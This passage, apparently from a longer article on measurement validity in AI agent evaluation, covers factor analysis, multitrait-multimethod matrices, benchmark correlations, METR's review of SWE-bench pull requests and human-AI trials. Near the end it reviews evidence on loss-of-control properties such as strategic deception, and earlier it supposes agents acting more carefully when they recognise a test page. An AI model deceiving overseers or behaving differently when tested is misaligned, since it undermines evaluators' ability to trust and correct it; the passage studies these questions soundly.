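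They tested their predictions on combinations of model and scaffold that were not in the training data, although each model and scaffold had appeared there separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 using only each task's average success rate and 0.949 for an analysis that had already seen all the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding AUCs were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935. Most of the predictive power therefore came from task difficulty, but adding model and scaffold ability closed most of the remaining gap to the analysis that had seen the results.

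The formula gives a scaffold the same benefit for every language model, which isn't always realistic. For example, a scaffold that prevents formatting errors helps a model that often makes them much more than a model that never does. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model-environment pair, but that alone wouldn't show whether a scaffold helps one model more than another.

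Ge and colleagues warn that adding the two abilities may stop working as developers increasingly train language models for particular scaffolds. Even where it works, the method estimates a single ability to complete coding tasks and doesn't distinguish between reading the evidence in an error message and remembering how someone fixed a similar bug.

### What it would take to find evidence use

Factor analysis usually can't show whether SeekBench's three competencies are separate. Three scores have only three correlations, and a single-factor model has three loadings, which can usually be set to reproduce those correlations exactly. A single factor would therefore fit perfectly even if the competencies were distinct.

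Three measures of each competency would give 36 correlations, but SeekBench's six agents can differ along at most five dimensions. The correlations would also be very noisy. With six agents, 95% of chance correlations between two unrelated measures fall between −0.81 and 0.81. SeekBench's seven question sets don't help much because they only add scores for the same six agents, all of which use the same base model.

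Estimates of discrimination can be unstable even with much larger samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their language models into halves and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions in one half. In the other half, those questions had only 28% of their original discrimination. Limiting extreme estimates raised that figure to 68%. Evaluators who choose questions by their discrimination should therefore check those questions on new agents.

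A better study would choose its questions to separate evidence use from recall. An evaluator could run a confirmatory analysis with these loadings, plus a general factor that affects every question:

| Type of question | Loads on recall | Loads on evidence use |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts, without search | Yes | No |
| Invented facts, with search | No | Yes |
| Familiar facts on edited pages, with search | Yes, negatively | Yes |
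| Familiar facts on ordinary pages, with search | Yes | Yes |

The edited pages are the most informative because recall and evidence use have opposite effects on the answer. If explaining the results required both factors, and the loadings had the predicted signs in a new sample of agents, we would have good reason to think that evidence use varies separately from recall. The evaluator would need at least several dozen agents with different base models, and would have to run each scaffold with several of those models.

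Even then, the factor would describe differences between agents, not a mechanism inside any of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If agents had 100 small, unrelated skills and each benchmark drew on a random 60 of them, two benchmarks would share about 36 skills, so their scores would correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. An analysis would find a strong general factor, although each agent had only 100 unrelated skills.

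An ability can also be present in every agent without producing a factor. If all the agents followed the edited pages every time, evidence use would cause no differences in their scores, so the analysis would not detect it.

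## Checking scores against other measures and real outcomes

A strong general factor can also come from the scoring method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Intelligence and voice quality aren't that closely related, so the raters' general impression of each teacher had probably influenced both ratings. Psychologists call this a halo effect. An LLM judge that gives higher marks to confident prose could create a similar correlation between agents' scores for groundedness and calibration.

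Evaluators can look for problems with construct validity by collecting convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of one competency agree, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different competencies don't agree too closely. Criterion evidence shows that scores predict an outcome that matters, such as whether customers get correct answers.

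### Separating the trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put convergent and discriminant evidence into a single table. They called every test a "trait-method unit", meaning a trait combined with a method of measuring it. A groundedness score from traces, for example, depends partly on how grounded the agent is and partly on how raters read traces. An evaluator who measures only one trait or uses only one method can't tell how much each contributes. Campbell and Fiske therefore measured several traits by several methods and tabulated every correlation. Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that this gave researchers a practical procedure, which the nomological network had not.

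They looked for four things in the table:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

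The first of these is convergent evidence and the rest are discriminant, which real data often don't meet. In a 1934 study, pupils rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. The two measures of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, while the pupils' ratings of *different* traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Campbell and Fiske found that such method effects were typical.

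Convergent evidence also requires methods that are different enough from each other. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions of one continuum, running from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different methods (validity). Two LLM judges that score the same traces are close to the reliability end, so their agreement is weak convergent evidence.

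### Two competencies or one method

In an invented example, an evaluator measures groundedness and calibration in 100 agents with different base models, using two methods:

| | Trace coding | Edited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Share of factual claims that the retrieved pages support, according to raters | Share of runs in which the agent's claims follow a passage that the evaluator has altered |
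| Calibration | Share of runs in which the agent answers if raters consider its evidence sufficient, and declines if they don't | Share of runs in which the agent answers if the key page is there, and declines if the evaluator has removed it |

The results might look like this, with each measure's reliability in brackets and the same-competency correlations in bold:

| | Groundedness, traces | Calibration, traces | Groundedness, edits | Calibration, edits |
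|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, traces | (0.70) | | | |
| Calibration, traces | 0.25 | (0.72) | | |
| Groundedness, edits | **0.42** | 0.12 | (0.60) | |
| Calibration, edits | 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.65) |

This pattern supports treating groundedness and calibration as separate competencies. Agents whose claims match their sources also tend to follow altered passages, and that link is stronger than any link between groundedness and calibration. The fourth requirement doesn't apply because two competencies have only one relation between them, so there is no pattern of relations to compare.

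The same study could instead have produced this matrix:

| | Groundedness, traces | Calibration, traces | Groundedness, edits | Calibration, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, traces | (0.70) | | | |
| Calibration, traces | 0.55 | (0.72) | | |
| Groundedness, edits | **0.12** | 0.09 | (0.60) | |
| Calibration, edits | 0.08 | **0.10** | 0.50 | (0.65) |

In this example, the scores agree only when they come from the same method. Raters who favour tidy writing might have raised both trace scores. Agents that become more careful when they recognise an edited page as part of a test might do well on both edit scores. An evaluator who relied only on coded traces would see the 0.55 correlation and could easily conclude that good agents are both grounded and well calibrated.

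If all six correlations were about 0.45, the measures would converge without discriminating, and one general ability could explain all six. Robert Thorndike found a similar pattern in a test of social intelligence in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test that used different kinds of task. Campbell and Fiske concluded that these data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate trait.

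Even with 100 agents, the gap between 0.42 and 0.25 in the first version of the matrix could easily be due to chance, and we could learn almost nothing from six agents, the number in SeekBench. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise the original procedure for lacking formal significance tests and for mixing real relations with measurement error. Their version measures each combination of trait and method with several indicators, then estimates and tests the correlations after removing the error. They illustrate it with data on 18,047 people, far more than the number of unrelated agents anyone could test.

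### Correcting for unreliable measures

A correlation of 0.42 between two measures of groundedness looks disappointing. But random error lowers correlations, because luck in one measure has nothing to do with luck in the other. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

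With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, this gives

0.42 / √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.65

The two measures therefore agree fairly well, though they are not interchangeable. The correction also raises discriminant correlations. In the first matrix, the correlation between groundedness and calibration in the trace scores rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The correction makes the estimate less precise as well. With 100 agents, a rough 95% interval around 0.42 widens from 0.24–0.57 to 0.38–0.88 after the correction, even if we know the reliabilities exactly.

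The evaluator has to choose the right kind of reliability for the correction. Suppose two raters who code the same traces agree at 0.9, but reliability across questions is only 0.7 because the agents' scores would shift on new questions. Using 0.9 instead of 0.7 would give a corrected correlation of only 0.57. If both scores come from the same runs, a lucky search can raise both. The observed correlation is then already too high, and the correction inflates it further.

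This kind of correction doesn't remove method effects, because a rater's consistent preference counts as reliable variance. In the second matrix, the correction would raise the misleading 0.55 to 0.77.

### What published comparisons have found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the broadest test of this kind on language models. Every task takes a single turn, so none of the benchmarks tests agents. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. In one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those 52.

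Desai and colleagues grouped the other 48 benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so they agreed but did not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. General ability could explain this pattern, and the study did not remove its effect. By contrast, safety benchmarks for refusal or bias often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others for the same concept.

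BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

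Desai and colleagues also tested for method effects among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. A shared scoring format was a stronger predictor of a high correlation between two benchmarks (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept was (0.138). When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks. LLM judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so grouping benchmarks by format was almost the same as grouping them by whether they tested refusal. The result could mean only that reasoning and comprehension benchmarks agree with each other but not with refusal benchmarks.

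Their analysis of bias benchmarks gives a clearer result. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender bias scores from different benchmarks, much as in the second invented matrix.

Researchers have also applied the matrix to models' personalities. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two questionnaires and counted a trait as distinct if its correlation with the same trait on the other questionnaire exceeded its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. But two questionnaires are very similar methods, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides a more demanding check. It compared models' self-reports with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts and found a gap between the two.

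#### Evidence use and faithful reasoning

There appears to be no published multitrait-multimethod test of evidence use. SeekBench coded traces and Zhang and Li edited data, but they studied different agents, so their results can't be correlated. The correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp can't substitute for such a test, because both benchmarks score only final answers.

The nearest evidence concerns faithfulness, meaning how well a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes existing metrics as only proxies for faithfulness, and argues that human judgement may not be a sound standard either, because people can see so little of what happens inside a model. Researchers can still check whether the metrics agree. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three faithfulness metrics correlated at 0.67 or more,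 but they were different formulas applied to the same interventions, so their agreement is weak evidence that another method would give the same result.

Different methods of measuring faithfulness can give very different figures. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports rates of 74.8% with one classifier and 94.8% with another, and argues that these and DeepSeek-R1's 39% in Anthropic's hint test measure different constructs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also recommends treating faithfulness metrics as a family. That may be right, but the metrics would also disagree if some of them were bad. Developers who claim that their metric measures a separate construct would need to show that it predicts something the others don't.

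Separating faithfulness from accuracy has better support. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), 185 of 790 correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and correctness and faithfulness were only weakly associated. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes correctness from groundedness in agents with memory systems. It also found that some apparent gains in groundedness were associated with differences in answer length, which is another possible method effect.

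### Code that passes tests but not review

Criterion evidence is easiest to collect for coding agents, because software maintainers already decide which changes to accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The code came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

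The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below the scores from SWE-bench Verified's automated tests before this adjustment, and 24 points below after it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes about as often as good human ones.

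Whether the gap is a flaw in the benchmark depends on what claim the scores are used to support. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests overstated how often the agents had succeeded. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. These are still evidence that the agent can fix bugs, but not that it can write code a project would accept. METR notes that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually get to revise their work after feedback.

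A benchmark can rank agents correctly even if its scores are much higher than maintainers' approval rates. For example, the ranking would be correct if maintainers approved exactly half of each agent's solutions that passed the tests. METR found that test scores rose faster than approval rates, by about 10 percentage points a year, which could eventually make the scores misleading. But this difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

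Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

#### Problems with the criterion

Pull request acceptance is an imperfect criterion too. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects turned down agents' pull requests for reasons including duplicated work, unwanted features and reviewers who had stopped responding. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and found workflow and timing problems as well as failed tests and incomplete fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's history and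 social ties with the project raised acceptance more than including tests did.

What happens to a pull request after it is accepted may matter more than the acceptance itself. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times the odds for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of the human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the higher odds do not necessarily mean that agents are less skilled.

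#### What a score adds to accuracy

To check the evidence-use score, a company could test many agents and then record how accurately each one answers customers after the manuals change. It could then calculate how much adding the evidence-use score improves a prediction based on test accuracy alone. Suppose test accuracy and the evidence-use score each correlate at 0.5 with later accuracy. If they correlate at 0.3 with each other, together they explain 38% of the variance in later accuracy, compared with 25% for either one alone. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, together they explain only 26%, so measuring evidence use separately is hardly worthwhile.

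Companies usually deploy only the agents that did well on a test, which makes it harder to study whether scores predict results in deployment. Within that narrow range of scores, even a good test may correlate weakly with later results. Tabassi and colleagues list predictive validity for real deployment among the open research needs for agents.

### Trials of people working with AI

A randomised trial can measure an outcome that people care about, such as how fast programmers work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use, usually by randomly giving some people access and others none. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.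 These results are compatible because the trial measured how AI use affected developers' speed, while the benchmark measured how many issues models could complete on their own.

That effect depends on the people as well as the agent. In an invented example, the same agent answers 80% of questions correctly for three groups:

| Participants | Without the agent | With the agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
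| Novices who accept every answer | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Experts who accept every answer | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Experts who correct three quarters of its mistakes | 90% | 95% | +5 points |

A company deciding whether to give its staff the agent needs this kind of result, but it is poor evidence of the agent's own competency. Experts who check the agent's sources may hide its careless use of them, and an agent that uses evidence well may still slow down people who don't trust it. Randomly assigning people to one of two agents would make the comparison fairer, but any difference in results would still depend on how people use the agents.

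Trials of this kind have other problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI and that a developer may update the model halfway through. The halo effect can also distort the scores, because if AI makes reports more fluent, graders may give them higher marks even though the analysis is no better.

### Validity criteria applied to loss of control

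*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is a review of 19 studies against validity criteria. The studies cover eight properties, such as strategic deception, that could contribute to developers losing control of an AI system. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 sets of ratings.

Three authors independently rated construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. For construct validity, they considered whether a measure agreed with other measures of the same property and whether it might overlap with measures of different properties. They left out criterion validity because these properties have no established gold standard.

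A study counted as strong evidence about a property if at least two of its three ratings were reasonable and none was insufficient. Only one of the 25 sets of ratings met this standard, and that study found evidence *against* situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. Twenty sets did not meet it because most of their ratings were cautionary, and four because they included an insufficient rating. None of the 25 included a reasonable rating for external validity.

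The ratings involve considerable judgement, and the raters were not fully independent because they had access to AI-generated lists of each study's weaknesses. When Uuk and colleagues considered how stricter and more lenient raters might have scored the same studies, the overall verdict on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".
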